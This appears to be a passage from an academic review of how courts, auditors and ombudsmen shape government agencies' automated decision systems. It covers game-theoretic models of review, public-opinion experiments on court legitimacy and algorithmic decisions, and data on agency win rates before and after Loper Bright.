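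In an invented example, an agency is building a system to detect benefit overpayments. It puts visible effort v into records and impact assessments, and hidden effort h into cleaning data and talking to caseworkers. The quality of the system is 8(√v + √h), and the burden of the effort on the agency is (v + h)². The overseer accepts the system if its quality is at least 17.3.

| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost | Quality minus cost |
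|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| With review | 1.86 | 0.64 | 17.3 | 6.25 | 11.06 |
| Same total effort, split evenly | 1.25 | 1.25 | 17.9 | 6.25 | 11.6 |

Review raises quality from 16 to 17.3. But extra effort becomes more burdensome as the total rises, so the agency cuts its hidden effort when it increases its visible effort. Splitting the same total effort evenly between the two would produce a better system, but the overseer would reject it, because an overseer who saw 1.25 units of visible effort would expect only about 0.88 units of hidden effort.

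The agency accepts the overseer's demands if it values the status quo at 11 but abandons the project if it values the status quo at 11.5, even though both players would then prefer the evenly split version to the status quo.

Whether society gains from review depends on what is wrong with the agency. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish "slack", when the agency makes too little effort, from "drift", when it pursues goals that society does not share. If the problem is slack and the extra effort only reduces officials' leisure, society benefits from an overseer stricter than itself, as long as the agency does not give up. If the problem is drift and the effort uses up public resources, making the agency work harder does harm. The agency does just enough for the overseer to consider the policy as good as the status quo, so society pays for the effort and gains nothing. Review then helps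 only if it stops the policy.

### Explanations as evidence

Matthew Stephenson's article *A Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* offers a reason for courts to demand explanations that they cannot fully follow. Under hard look review, American courts require agencies to justify their decisions in detail. Suppose an agency will make the effort to prepare a thorough explanation only if the policy is worth more than 5 to it. The agency will then prepare one for a policy worth 10, but not for a policy worth 3. A court that receives the explanation therefore learns that the agency values the policy highly, even if the judges cannot check the statistics.

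An agency's willingness to write a long explanation helps the court only if policies that benefit the agency also tend to be good from the court's point of view, which the article assumes. An agency might value a debt-collection system because it brings in money from people who owe nothing. Its willingness to explain that system at length would then be no reason for the court to approve it.

Burdensome procedures also affect how much an agency learns. They give an agency that would otherwise launch a system without research more reason to investigate first, but they give an agency that would launch only after favourable research less reason to start the research.

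### Why some disagreement helps

In *Working smart and hard?*, the political scientist Ian Turner (2017) models effort as an investment in an agency's ability to carry out its policies. The agency first chooses high or low effort, which determines how closely results will match its intentions. It then learns the circumstances and sets the policy. Finally, a court examines the agency's effort and upholds or overturns its action. Review sometimes has no influence on effort, but it does when the court's willingness to defer depends on how much effort the agency made.

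A later model, in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance* (Turner 2022), can be used to calculate how far the agency and the reviewer should disagree. Suppose a problem has severity 0 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.1. The agency learns the severity and wants a response of the same size. The reviewer wants a response smaller by a fixed amount d. If the reviewer overturns the agency's action, the response is 0. Each player's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

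High effort itself lowers the agency's payoff by 3 but reduces the expected loss from faulty implementation by 2. If the agency is defeated, it loses 0.5 from embarrassment and an expected 0.3 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.2 from having no response to problems that may need one.

- If d is below 1, the reviewer always upholds the agency. High effort would bring the agency 2 at a cost of 3, so it makes little effort.
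- If d is between 1 and 2.67, the reviewer upholds the agency only after high effort. High effort now brings the agency 2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.7, so it is worth the cost.
- If d is above 2.67, the reviewer always overturns the agency, which makes little effort because more would be useless.

A reviewer who somewhat disagrees with the agency therefore gets more effort from it than an ally would. This is an argument against letting ministers choose sympathetic auditors for their own departments, and also against appointing an auditor who opposes every use of software, since the agency would have no reason to try to satisfy that auditor.

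### When the reviewer judges the decision itself

In that example the reviewer sees only the agency's effort, so the agency's response cannot affect the ruling and the agency has no reason to distort it. Under substantive review the reviewer also sees the response, and the agency may choose one that hides what it knows. The table applies the conditions Turner derives, assuming low effort throughout.

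| Highest possible severity | Reviewer wants a response smaller by | Agency's response at severity 0 | Response at severity 1 | Response at highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the disagreement is 0.4, the agency can respond honestly. When it is 1, the reviewer wants no response to a problem of severity 1 and would overturn any response, so the agency avoids being overturned by acting as though there were no problem. When the disagreement is 2, the agency does nothing even about the most severe problem.

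In the bottom row, the agency exaggerates by treating a problem of severity 1 as one of severity 1.5, because the reviewer will accept the larger response and 1.5 is closer to what the agency wants than 0 is. The reviewer accepts the exaggeration as long as no more than 30 per cent of the problems are the milder kind. A welfare department might present moderate fraud as severe to justify a system it could not otherwise defend.

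Exaggeration hurts the reviewer too. At severity 1 it wants a response of 0.4 but gets 1.5. If it had examined only the agency's effort, it would have got 1. In the second row, substantive review gives the reviewer the response it wants at severity 1. Turner concludes that a reviewer can sometimes do better under rules that restrict it to procedure, but this depends on the kind of distortion substantive review would cause.

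*Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking* (Patty and Turner 2021) models an expert who recommends a policy and an overseer with different goals who accepts or rejects it. The recommendation has to persuade the overseer as well as solve the problem, so an expert who knows that the best option looks suspicious may recommend something else. The power to reject can therefore lead the expert to make what Patty and Turner call "pathological policy choices", and the overseer may end up with less control than if it had no such power. These effects depend on how closely the players' goals match, how important the decision is and how uncertain the right policy is.

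### Giving up a better model

The same pressure can affect an agency's choice of software. Suppose caseworkers make 150 errors in every 1,000 decisions. A set of fixed rules that anyone can read would make 100. A machine-learning model would make 60, but nobody can explain its individual decisions. The reviewing body always accepts the rules, but it strikes down the model with probability s because the agency cannot give adequate reasons. After a defeat, the agency has to go back to caseworkers, and it considers the embarrassment as bad as another 30 errors.

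For the agency, the expected cost of the opaque model is

60(1 − s) + 180s = 60 + 120s

This exceeds the rules' cost of 100 if s is above one third. At s = 0.5, the opaque model has an expected cost of 120, so the agency chooses the rules and makes 40 more errors per 1,000 decisions than it would without review. The reviewing body never sees the better model and has no record of the harm.

But agencies can be wrong about their software. Suppose a share w of agencies have opaque models that really make 200 errors, although the supplier has convinced them that the figure is 60. These agencies do the same calculation and also choose the rules. Without review the average number of errors would be 60 + 140w, and with review it is 100. Review therefore reduces errors if w is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. In general, review still pays if

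(share of bad models) × (errors avoided by dropping one) > (share of good models) × (errors added by dropping one)

In this example, the condition is 100w > 40(1 − w). A full account would also subtract the cost of review and add the value of having reasons. Claimants who can read a rule may notice a mistake and appeal, so the rules might leave fewer lasting errors than their initial error rate implies.

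The reviewing body could do better if it made agencies test their models on past cases and accepted the models that passed. If the test worked perfectly, agencies would keep the good models and replace the bad ones with rules, for an average of 60 + 40w errors. With w = 0.2, that is 68 errors, against 88 without review and 100 when the threat of defeat drives every agency to use the rules. The reviewer would need reliable test results, but would not need to understand how the models work.

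### Bailouts and endorsements

Review can also make an agency or a minister less careful. Under the "bailout effect" described in the previous section, politicians take risks because a court may stop a bad policy. *Judicial review and democratic failure* models a leader who chooses between a normal policy and a bold one. Competent leaders know which is right, while incompetent leaders know only that the normal policy usually is. If incompetent leaders always chose the normal policy, voters would take any bold policy as proof of competence, so some incompetent leaders gamble on one to win votes. A judge with imperfect information then upholds or strikes down the bold policies. Her influence on the leader's reputation, which the paper calls the "legitimation effect", usually discourages the gamble, but the bailout effect can outweigh it.

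A better-informed judge can make policy slightly worse. In one numerical case in the paper, half of all leaders are competent and the normal policy is right 80 per cent of the time. If the judge's own information is barely better than a coin toss, she defers to every leader. Incompetent leaders then gamble 12 per cent of the time, and 86.42 per cent of final policies are right. If her information is right about 70 per cent of the time, she starts to rely on it and strikes down some good policies. Incompetent leaders also gamble more often, 15 per cent of the time, and the share of final policies that are right falls to 86.26 per cent. The paper finds that judicial review helps voters under other conditions, but this case shows that giving reviewers more expertise need not improve policy once leaders adjust to it.

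In the same case, approval can help a leader who has made a bad choice. When a leader proposes a bold policy, voters put the chance that he is competent at 0.57. If the better-informed judge upholds the policy, the estimate rises to 0.71, and if she strikes it down, it falls to 0.39. She upholds about 30 per cent of the wrong bold policies she reviews, and the incompetent leaders behind them get the same boost to their reputations as competent ones.

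Voters in this model know how accurate the judge is, so they give her approval the right weight on average. Real voters may overestimate how carefully a reviewer looked. Suppose 60 per cent of government systems are good, and an audit office approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones. Its approval should raise the estimated chance that a system is good from 60 to 69 per cent. If people wrongly believe that the office approves only 20 per cent of bad systems, they will put the chance at 87 per cent. An agency with a bad system then has a reason to welcome a superficial audit. The Australian government used an ombudsman's 2017 report to defend Robodebt.

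### Too much accountability

*Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson 2014) traces several problems, including gambling to impress voters, to accountability itself. The usual case for accountability is that people can replace bad officials, and that officials who want to keep their jobs have a reason to perform well. But even when everyone is rational, an official who wants to look competent will do what people expect a competent official to do, and this may be the wrong action if people cannot tell which action is right.

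Gersen and Stephenson describe five forms of the problem. In "pandering", an official chooses a popular policy she believes is wrong. In "posturing", she takes a bold risk when she thinks the conventional choice is better. "Persistence" means keeping a policy when the evidence no longer supports it. "Populism" means harming an unpopular group more than even the public thinks is right, and "political correctness" means favouring a sympathetic group more than the public thinks is right.

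Persistence is a particular danger with faulty software because withdrawing a system suggests that the agency should never have introduced it. An official who discovers an error may therefore keep quiet and hope nobody else notices. Populism could lead an agency to set a fraud detector to flag too many people, since voters are more likely to notice the fraudsters it catches than the innocent people it investigates.

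One remedy is to make officials less accountable, for example by giving them longer terms or keeping some decisions confidential. Another is to add an overseer, though Gersen and Stephenson warn that this can also make the distortion worse. For example, an ombudsman's public criticism might lead an agency to fix an error, or it might make the agency more stubborn because fixing it would now look like an admission of guilt.

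### Where software departs from the models

The shift towards visible effort probably carries over to automated decisions. In universal credit, outsiders could see the regulations and payment dates, but not the decision against programming a warning for large swings in income. A reviewer who rewards agencies for complete files could have approved that system without discovering the omission.

Turner's model assumes that the reviewer observes effort directly, whereas someone who reviews software usually sees documents about it. Stephenson's signalling argument works only if explanations take substantial effort to produce. If an agency can copy an impact assessment from a template or have a language model draft one, a long document is no longer evidence that the agency values the policy or did the work. A test on real cases is harder to fake, provided the agency does not choose the cases.

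The models also involve only one policy and one ruling. An agency can retrain its software or change a threshold after an audit, so approval of one version may not apply to the next. But repeated reviews might give the overseer more influence. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the overseer cannot credibly threaten to reject a policy that is better than the status quo, even if the threat would make the agency work harder. An auditor who returns every year could make that threat credible by building a reputation for strictness.

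Their conclusion that an agency has no reason to conceal its work may not hold either. It assumes that the agency and the overseer have broadly the same values, and that disclosure reveals useful effort. An agency that knows its debt notices are unlawful would gain nothing from letting an auditor see how it calculates them.

An agency may also know less than these models assume. In Turner's model, the agency always learns the right response, so substantive review can suppress real expertise. But an agency that buys an automated system whose workings are a trade secret may have little idea how good it is. Close review then does less harm, because the agency has less knowledge to hide or ignore.

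Rejecting software may not restore the status quo. By the time Johnson won, the department had been making payments under the faulty rule for years. An agency may also have dismissed the caseworkers its software replaced. A court that knows this has more reason to uphold a poor system, and an agency that expects the court to do so has less reason to improve the system.

Finally, every overseer in these models can stop a policy, but an ombudsman cannot. Suppose an ombudsman criticises half of all opaque models, and agencies withdraw 40 per cent of those she criticises. The opaque model in the earlier example then has an expected cost of 93, made up of 60 for errors, 0.5 × 30 for embarrassment and 0.2 × 90 for a return to caseworkers. Agencies keep their opaque models because the rules would cost 100. They therefore still launch a model that makes 60 errors, but agencies that have unknowingly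 bought one that makes 200 will launch it too.

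## Experiments on public support for reviewing bodies and automated decisions

Stephenson's and Vanberg's models rely on voters to punish a government that defies a court, but only evidence about real people can show whether voters would do so. Political scientists have studied how the US Supreme Court's public standing changes after rulings people dislike. Other researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical decisions made by government software. Very little work combines the two, so it is unclear how the public would react if an agency rejected an ombudsman's finding about its software.

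### Whether unpopular rulings cost a court support

The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira hold that diffuse support for the Supreme Court survives most unpopular rulings. They argue that Americans learn loyalty to the Court when they are young and that its symbols reinforce this loyalty. In WashU's *Post-Dobbs, Supreme Court's legitimacy at risk*, Gibson says that the robes, the grand building and the deference shown to the justices make the Court look removed from ordinary politics, so people accept even rulings they did not want. The standard example is *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. *Supremely Polarizing* (Davis and Hitt, 2026) cites research by Gibson, Caldeira and Spence which found that this ruling did little damage to public views of the Court's role.

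Mondak argued that courts lose legitimacy by supporting unpopular policies, but in 1997 he and Smithey proposed that the loss is temporary. They suggested that memories of the ruling fade while people who value democracy still have a reason to support the courts, a process they called "values-based regeneration". Recovery is less likely in Bartels and Johnston's (2013) account, in which people compare the Supreme Court's rulings with their own ideology and support it less as the distance grows. Support should therefore stay low for as long as the Court keeps ruling the same way.

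In June 2022, the US Supreme Court severely tested its public support by ending the national right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, compared three surveys from before the ruling with two from after it, all using the same three questions to measure diffuse support. The share of people who gave no supportive answers rose from about 30 per cent before *Dobbs* to the low 40s afterwards, and did not change significantly between July 2022 and February 2023. The loss therefore lasted at least six months, although more than half of the public still gave at least one supportive answer. The result is more persuasive because Gibson had long argued that unpopular rulings do little harm.

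These surveys questioned different people at different times, so something other than *Dobbs* may have caused part of the loss. Gibson accepts that a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would be better evidence, though many participants drop out of panels.

Other surveys found a larger fall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Politicians in robes* describes a study that used 18 national surveys since 2005, and reports that trust in the Court fell from 68 per cent in 2019 to 46 per cent in 2022. Matthew Levendusky, the study's lead author, told the University of Pennsylvania that there was no real evidence of polarisation in views of the Court before 2022, but a clear partisan divide afterwards. However, Bartels and Kramon (2024) class trust and confidence as forms of specific support, so some of the 22-point fall could reverse if the Court issued rulings that its critics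 liked.

Gibson also looked for signs of regeneration. In 2022, approval of *Dobbs* predicted support for the Court much more strongly among people who had heard a lot about the ruling. By February 2023, this extra effect had shrunk by about two thirds. Belief in the rule of law was by then the strongest predictor of support. After controlling for other differences, people who believed in it most scored 0.34 higher on support for the Court than those who believed in it least, with both measured on scales from 0 to 1. This fits Mondak and Smithey's theory, but no survey measured these beliefs immediately after the ruling, so Gibson could not tell whether their influence had weakened and then recovered.

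Davis and Hitt think a single disappointing ruling rarely reduces diffuse support, but a long series of rulings that favour one party can. They added two new national surveys to their earlier ones and found that Republicans consistently expressed more diffuse support than Democrats, regardless of which company ran the poll or how they analysed the answers.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants about a ruling they will dislike and then measure their support for the Court. When this has no effect, scholars have often taken it as evidence that diffuse support does not depend on specific support. Davis and Hitt reply that nobody should expect one exposure to undo a loyalty built up over years. They are right that such experiments cannot rule out gradual erosion. But their own surveys cannot prove that a series of disliked rulings erodes support, because Democrats may instead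 have turned against the Court after hearing their party's leaders criticise it.

The Court has so far kept its powers despite losing support. Davis and Hitt reviewed two decades of polls on proposals such as term limits for justices and a larger Court, and concluded that its remaining support is probably enough to prevent reform.

If the same pattern holds for other reviewing bodies, one unpopular finding is less risky for an ombudsman than Choper's advice to ration challenges suggests. A series of findings that all seem to help the same side is a greater risk. An ombudsman whose every report defends benefit claimants against a fraud-detection system could get a reputation for favoring claimants, even if every report is correct.

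### What makes people accept an automated decision

The most detailed experiment on government software, from 2022, is in Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions*. They recruited 294 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small online tasks. Each read 30 short descriptions of decisions made by a computer program, while another 305 people read about similar decisions made by humans. The descriptions varied at random in subject, data source and the share of decisions that turned out to be wrong, from 10 to 50 per cent. Those about software also varied in whether the agency told citizens that a program made the decision, hired a professional to oversee it, or did neither. Participants used a slider to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100.

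Software decisions received an average rating of +9 when the agency hired an overseer, −4 when it notified citizens and −26 when it did neither. Human decisions averaged −9. Overseen software scored higher than humans working alone, but the comparison favours the software because the descriptions of human decisions did not mention an overseer. The −26 rating may also exaggerate the benefit of notification and oversight, because participants in that group read a sentence stating that the agency provided neither. People who had read nothing on the subject might have been less critical.

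Waldman and Martin found that an overseer made more difference when the decision was more important, the opposite of what they had expected. In the table, the middle column averages all the software decisions on each subject, and the last column compares having an overseer with only telling citizens about the program.

| Decision | Average rating | Gain from an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | 1.9 | 2.3 (not statistically significant) |
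| How to divide school funds | −7.8 | 8.7 |
| Where police patrol | −5.5 | 16.8 |
| Which health services a patient receives | −11.3 | 12.7 |
| Who leaves prison on parole | −13.5 | 19.0 |

Each extra ten percentage points of wrong decisions also lowered the rating, by 10.8 for software and by 14.8 for humans. Across all subjects, hiring an overseer raised the rating of software by 11.1 compared with telling citizens about it. An agency could therefore gain about as much perceived legitimacy by hiring an overseer as by making ten fewer mistakes in every 100 decisions.

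The researchers varied the error rate separately from the presence of an overseer, so the overseer in these descriptions did not reduce errors. Participants gave the agency credit simply for having an overseer. In practice, officials who oversee algorithms often do it poorly. An agency that wants to protect a bad system therefore has an incentive to appoint an overseer without fixing the system's errors.

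The results on data are less clear. Waldman and Martin say in their introduction that the source of the data neither raised nor lowered legitimacy. But their analysis shows that using people's online browsing data, instead of data collected for the decision, lowered ratings by 8.3 for software and 22.8 for humans. Both effects were statistically significant. If the analysis is right, data protection authorities can expect some public sympathy when they object to an agency's use of such data.

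Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk do not represent the American public, and Waldman and Martin did not claim they did. They aimed to compare the influence of different features, which a randomized experiment can do even with an unrepresentative sample, so the ranking of the features matters more than the exact scores.

Martin and Waldman's (2022) companion study of private firms, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, found that notices and impact statements did not generally make the firms' decisions seem more legitimate. Notices did better in the government study, perhaps because people expect more of governments than of firms, or because the blunt wording of the no-oversight condition made notices look more useful.

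Explanations relate more directly to procedural review. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two survey experiments with representative samples, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police operate. Explanations increased trust, but that system makes recommendations to people who contact the police. Someone who receives an explanation for a debt notice may react differently, particularly if the explanation shows that the notice is wrong.

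Whether a person gains or loses from a decision also seems to affect what they want from the agency. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China. Accountability mattered most to perceived legitimacy when the AI system's decision imposed a loss, while effectiveness mattered more when the decision brought a benefit. Reviewing bodies mostly hear from people who have lost something, and these are the cases in which the public appears to value accountability most. The many people who receive correct payments on time through the same software may care more about keeping it running.

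These experiments all concern steps an agency or firm takes itself, or accountability in general. No published public-sector experiment appears to have tested whether people find a decision more acceptable when they are offered an appeal to an independent tribunal or told that an outside auditor has tested the software. Waldman and Martin chose simple forms of governance partly because they thought ordinary people might not be familiar with stronger ones, such as legal remedies. The hired professional in their study is the closest substitute, but someone on the agency's payroll lacks the independence an outside body is supposed to provide.

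### Who should hold the agency to account

One recent experiment varied who supervises a government AI system. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people in China to imagine that they were about to receive a welfare payment. The city's social security bureau used an AI system to calculate the amount, and staff confirmed it. Depending on the version, a supervisory group of political leaders, experts or citizens could demand explanations from the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it. Each participant read three of the nine versions and rated them for fairness, acceptability and trust on seven-point scales.

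Experts ranked last among the supervisors, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to rank first because they could understand the technology. On trust, experts scored 0.18 points below citizens, and citizens scored 0.12 points above political leaders. Participants also trusted the arrangement 0.30 points more when officials, rather than developers, had to answer for the system.

These differences are statistically significant but small. The gap between citizens and experts is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a citizens' group would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an expert group only about 54 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects would have been larger if the story had included an error, because people demand more accountability after a visible failure. That is plausible, but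 the experiment did not test it. Every version of the story included a supervisory group, so the experiment cannot show how much people value having one.

Wang and colleagues point out that many experts in China have links to the government, so participants may have given experts a low rating because they doubted the experts' independence, rather than because they dislike expertise. An audit office staffed by statisticians might be better received in a country where people see auditors as independent. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that hiring data scientists will automatically increase a reviewing body's public support.

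American evidence is consistent with this, though it concerns agencies rather than their reviewers. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,200 adults about AI tools for law enforcement. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a discovery. The descriptions varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI would use the tool, whether it would predict crime or look for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it well. People clearly preferred the sheriff, but the agency's resources and expertise made no detectable difference to their attitudes.

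One explanation is that people who cannot judge software rely on how they already feel about the institution using it. If they judge reviewing bodies the same way, a familiar but poorly equipped ombudsman could attract more support than an obscure office with excellent engineers. Voters in Stephenson's model also know the reviewer's track record, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Schiff and colleagues gave participants that information.

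### From stated attitudes to punishing defiance

Ombudsmen, audit offices and data protection authorities do not appear to have been studied experimentally in the way the Supreme Court has, and results about the Court may not apply to them. If robes and a grand courtroom help protect judges from the effects of unpopular rulings, an ombudsman who has neither is less protected. An ombudsman may also have less to lose because, as Gibson notes, an event can hardly change people's attitudes to an institution if they are unaware of it. Most people knew about *Dobbs*, but few are likely to read an audit of benefit software. Audit findings, whether popular or unpopular, might therefore have little effect on public support for the audit office.

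Attitudes to software also differ from the reactions that the models require. Waldman and Martin study perceptions because these affect whether citizens comply with an agency, and *Fair governance with humans and machines* gives the same reason. The models instead depend on voters punishing defiance of a reviewer, including voters the decision never affected. The two reactions can conflict, because a claimant reassured by an overseer may be less likely to complain or to support a challenge.

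Evidence on courts gives some reason to doubt that voters would reliably step in. Davis and Hitt cite 2025 work by Bartels and Kramon, which found that the Supreme Court could not secure wide public acceptance of its election rulings when this mattered most. Davis and Hitt also found that people who strongly supported the rule of law in principle gave the Court more diffuse support, while those who defended the rule of law against recent acts of executive overreach gave it less. The people most likely to object when a government breaks the rules may therefore be among those least attached to the Court.

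In their experiment, participants' support for the rule of law affected whether they accepted rulings that made democracy harder to practise, but the effect depended on whether the ruling benefited their own group or another. If voters respond to findings about automated decisions in the same way, they might punish an agency for ignoring a finding about pensions but excuse it for ignoring one about asylum claims.

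Schiff and colleagues came a little closer to measuring action by asking whether people would pay higher taxes to fund an AI tool and share personal data to improve it. Participants said they were more willing to do so for a local sheriff than for the FBI. But they could say yes without having to pay or share anything, and the questions concerned support for an agency, not punishment for defying a reviewer.

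No published experiment appears to test directly whether people back a reviewing body against a technical agency, or whether the body's competence affects their choice. Researchers could test both with existing methods. Participants would read that a benefits agency's software had sent out debt notices and that an ombudsman had found many of them wrong. Half would learn that in past inquiries she had objected to 80 per cent of faulty systems and 20 per cent of sound ones. The other half would learn that she had objected to 50 per cent of each, so they could infer nothing about the software from her objection. Within each half, some would read that the agency had corrected the notices and the rest that it had refused.

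Before and after reading about the finding, participants would estimate the chance that the software was faulty. They would then say whether they would vote for the minister responsible, and decide whether to donate part of their fee to a group campaigning for the agency to comply. Stephenson's model predicts that the minister will lose more votes over a refusal when the ombudsman has the better record. If the loss is the same for both records, people are either defending the ombudsman's authority regardless of her competence or ignoring her record. Their estimates would help to distinguish these explanations.

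The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose a refusal reduces support for the minister by 10 percentage points more when the ombudsman has the better record. Researchers would need about 3,100 participants, divided equally among the four versions, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 12,500. Repeating the experiment with a court in place of the ombudsman would show how much the results depend on the authority of judges, and a follow-up survey some months later would show whether participants still held the refusal against the minister.

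## What counts of rulings, recommendations and audits show

Over the past century, American agencies have won more than half of their disputes over statutes in the federal appeals courts, and they eventually carry out most recommendations from Congress's audit office. Few of these disputes and recommendations concern software, and the figures cover only matters that someone chose to raise. Auditors in the Netherlands and Australia have examined automated systems directly, but only a few systems.

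### Deference to technical judgment

The leading American case on deference to technical judgment is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in permanent storage, would not harm the environment. An environmental group sued because nobody could be sure of that. The Supreme Court ruled for the commission without dissent, holding that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

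The commission still had to consider the relevant factors and connect its facts to its conclusion. Eighteen days later, in *State Farm*, the same Court ruled against a road safety agency that had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not explained why it did not require airbags alone. An agency must therefore give reasons even when courts defer to its technical judgment.

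A court has less reason to trust a benefits agency's expertise in predicting fraud if the agency has not compared its fraud scores with the results of finished investigations. The agency might cite *Baltimore Gas* to defend the scores, but that case concerned a prediction about waste buried for thousands of years, which no one could test.

A separate doctrine, *Chevron*, governed deference on the meaning of statutes. From 1984 it required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges preferred another. The Supreme Court abandoned it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still give weight to the agency's view if it is persuasive, an approach known as *Skidmore* respect.

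Suppose a statute lets an agency recover overpayments, and the agency's software estimates them from annual income. Whether an estimate can count as an overpayment is a question of law, so after *Loper Bright* a court decides it without deferring to the agency. Courts still defer to the agency under *Baltimore Gas* on technical facts, such as how often the estimates are wrong. Most automated decisions depend on technical facts, such as whether two records belong to the same person or how well a score predicts fraud. *Loper Bright* matters less to these decisions, although a claimant who wins on the law may not need to dispute the statistics.

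The two kinds of deference overlap. Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen point out in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* that *Chevron* also covered scientific and technical questions that arose in interpreting a statute. Under *Loper Bright*, an agency's reading may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An agency therefore has a reason to present a legal question as a technical one.

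### How often agencies win in court

The best-known figures on *Chevron* come from the legal scholars Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, who examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 71 per cent of the time overall, 77.4 per cent when the court applied *Chevron*, 56 per cent under *Skidmore* and 38.5 per cent when the court gave no deference.

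Judges had some choice over which test to use, so these differences do not measure how much *Chevron* helped agencies. A judge who thought an agency was plainly wrong could call the statute unambiguous and skip the deferential part of the test. The weakest interpretations may therefore have ended up in the groups with less deference.

Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, compared agencies' win rates across whole periods. He used language models to find about 25,000 appeals court decisions on agencies' readings of statutes and to classify who won. He first trained the classifier on cases that law students had labelled by hand. Agencies won 58 per cent of cases in the appeals courts and 50 per cent in the Supreme Court. The appeals court rate stayed near 60 per cent while the official doctrine became steadily more deferential to agencies.

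He then compared rulings from shortly before and after *Chevron*, using periods of five to forty years and, in some versions, following the same judges and agencies. He judged the size of any effect against the average difference in agencies' success rates between two randomly chosen appeals courts, which was 5 percentage points. All but one of his appeals court estimates ruled out an effect that large, so which court heard a case may have mattered more to an agency's success than the doctrine did.

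Earlier studies found larger changes. Stiglitz cites Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, who found that appeals courts sided with agencies in 61 per cent of cases in 1975, 76 per cent in 1984, 81 per cent in 1985 and 76 per cent in 1988. Most of that rise came before *Chevron* could have had much effect, and comparing single years can make ordinary variation look like a trend.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) counted 91 lower court cases that seriously applied the new approach in the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Courts accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 52 of them (57 per cent), though they struck down a few of the agencies' rules anyway for other reasons. The result depended heavily on how the court framed the question.

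| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

In 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, courts also considered the *Skidmore* factors, such as how thorough and consistent the agency had been. Agencies won eight of those 15, about the same share as in the other 34.

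Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, and they present 57 per cent as a marked fall from the *Chevron* era. Their opponents accept the number, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the fall as a sign that judges are doing what the Supreme Court asked. However, in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright has not yet led to an anti-reg tsunami*, Justice Department lawyer Lindsay Clayton calls agencies' win rates "pretty consistent". Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reports a similar view from the department about appeals courts.

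Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. If the 91 cases were a random sample, the true win rate would probably lie between 47 and 67 per cent. This range is below Barnett and Walker's 71 per cent but includes Stiglitz's long-run 58 per cent. The 91 cases are also a small part of the litigation. Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in the first six months (Craig 2025, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*), though many citations do not involve a real dispute over its meaning.

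### Why win rates hide the effect of deference

Agencies can respond to deference by taking more legal risks, and Stiglitz uses a simple model to show what this does to win rates. An agency chooses how bold its reading of a statute will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge has a limit, and the limits are spread evenly over the same scale. The agency gains more from a bolder reading, but only if the judge who hears the case accepts it. With boldness x, its expected gain is

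x(1 − x)

The agency's expected gain, x(1 − x), is highest when the boldness of its reading, x, is 0.5, so it wins half its cases. Now suppose a new doctrine makes every judge tolerate 0.2 more boldness. If the agency kept its old reading, it would win 70 per cent of the time. But its expected gain is now x(1.2 − x), which is highest at x = 0.6, where it wins 60 per cent of the time. Because the agency adopts a bolder reading, its win rate rises by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

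When courts withdraw the deference, the sequence reverses. The agency wins only 40 per cent of the time with rules written at 0.6, until it goes back to writing them at 0.5. On this reasoning, the first cases after *Loper Bright* should show a larger fall in agencies' win rate than later ones, since many of the rules in dispute probably date from before the decision.

Win rates also depend on which disputes reach court. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that private parties settle clear cases and go to court over close ones, so a change in the law may not alter the share that either side wins. Stiglitz thinks this matters less for major regulations. American agencies issue only about 75 of them a year, and each can cost an industry over $100 million, so someone nearly always has a reason to sue. He cites an internal audit in which the Environmental Protection Agency found that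 80 per cent of its rules ended up in court.

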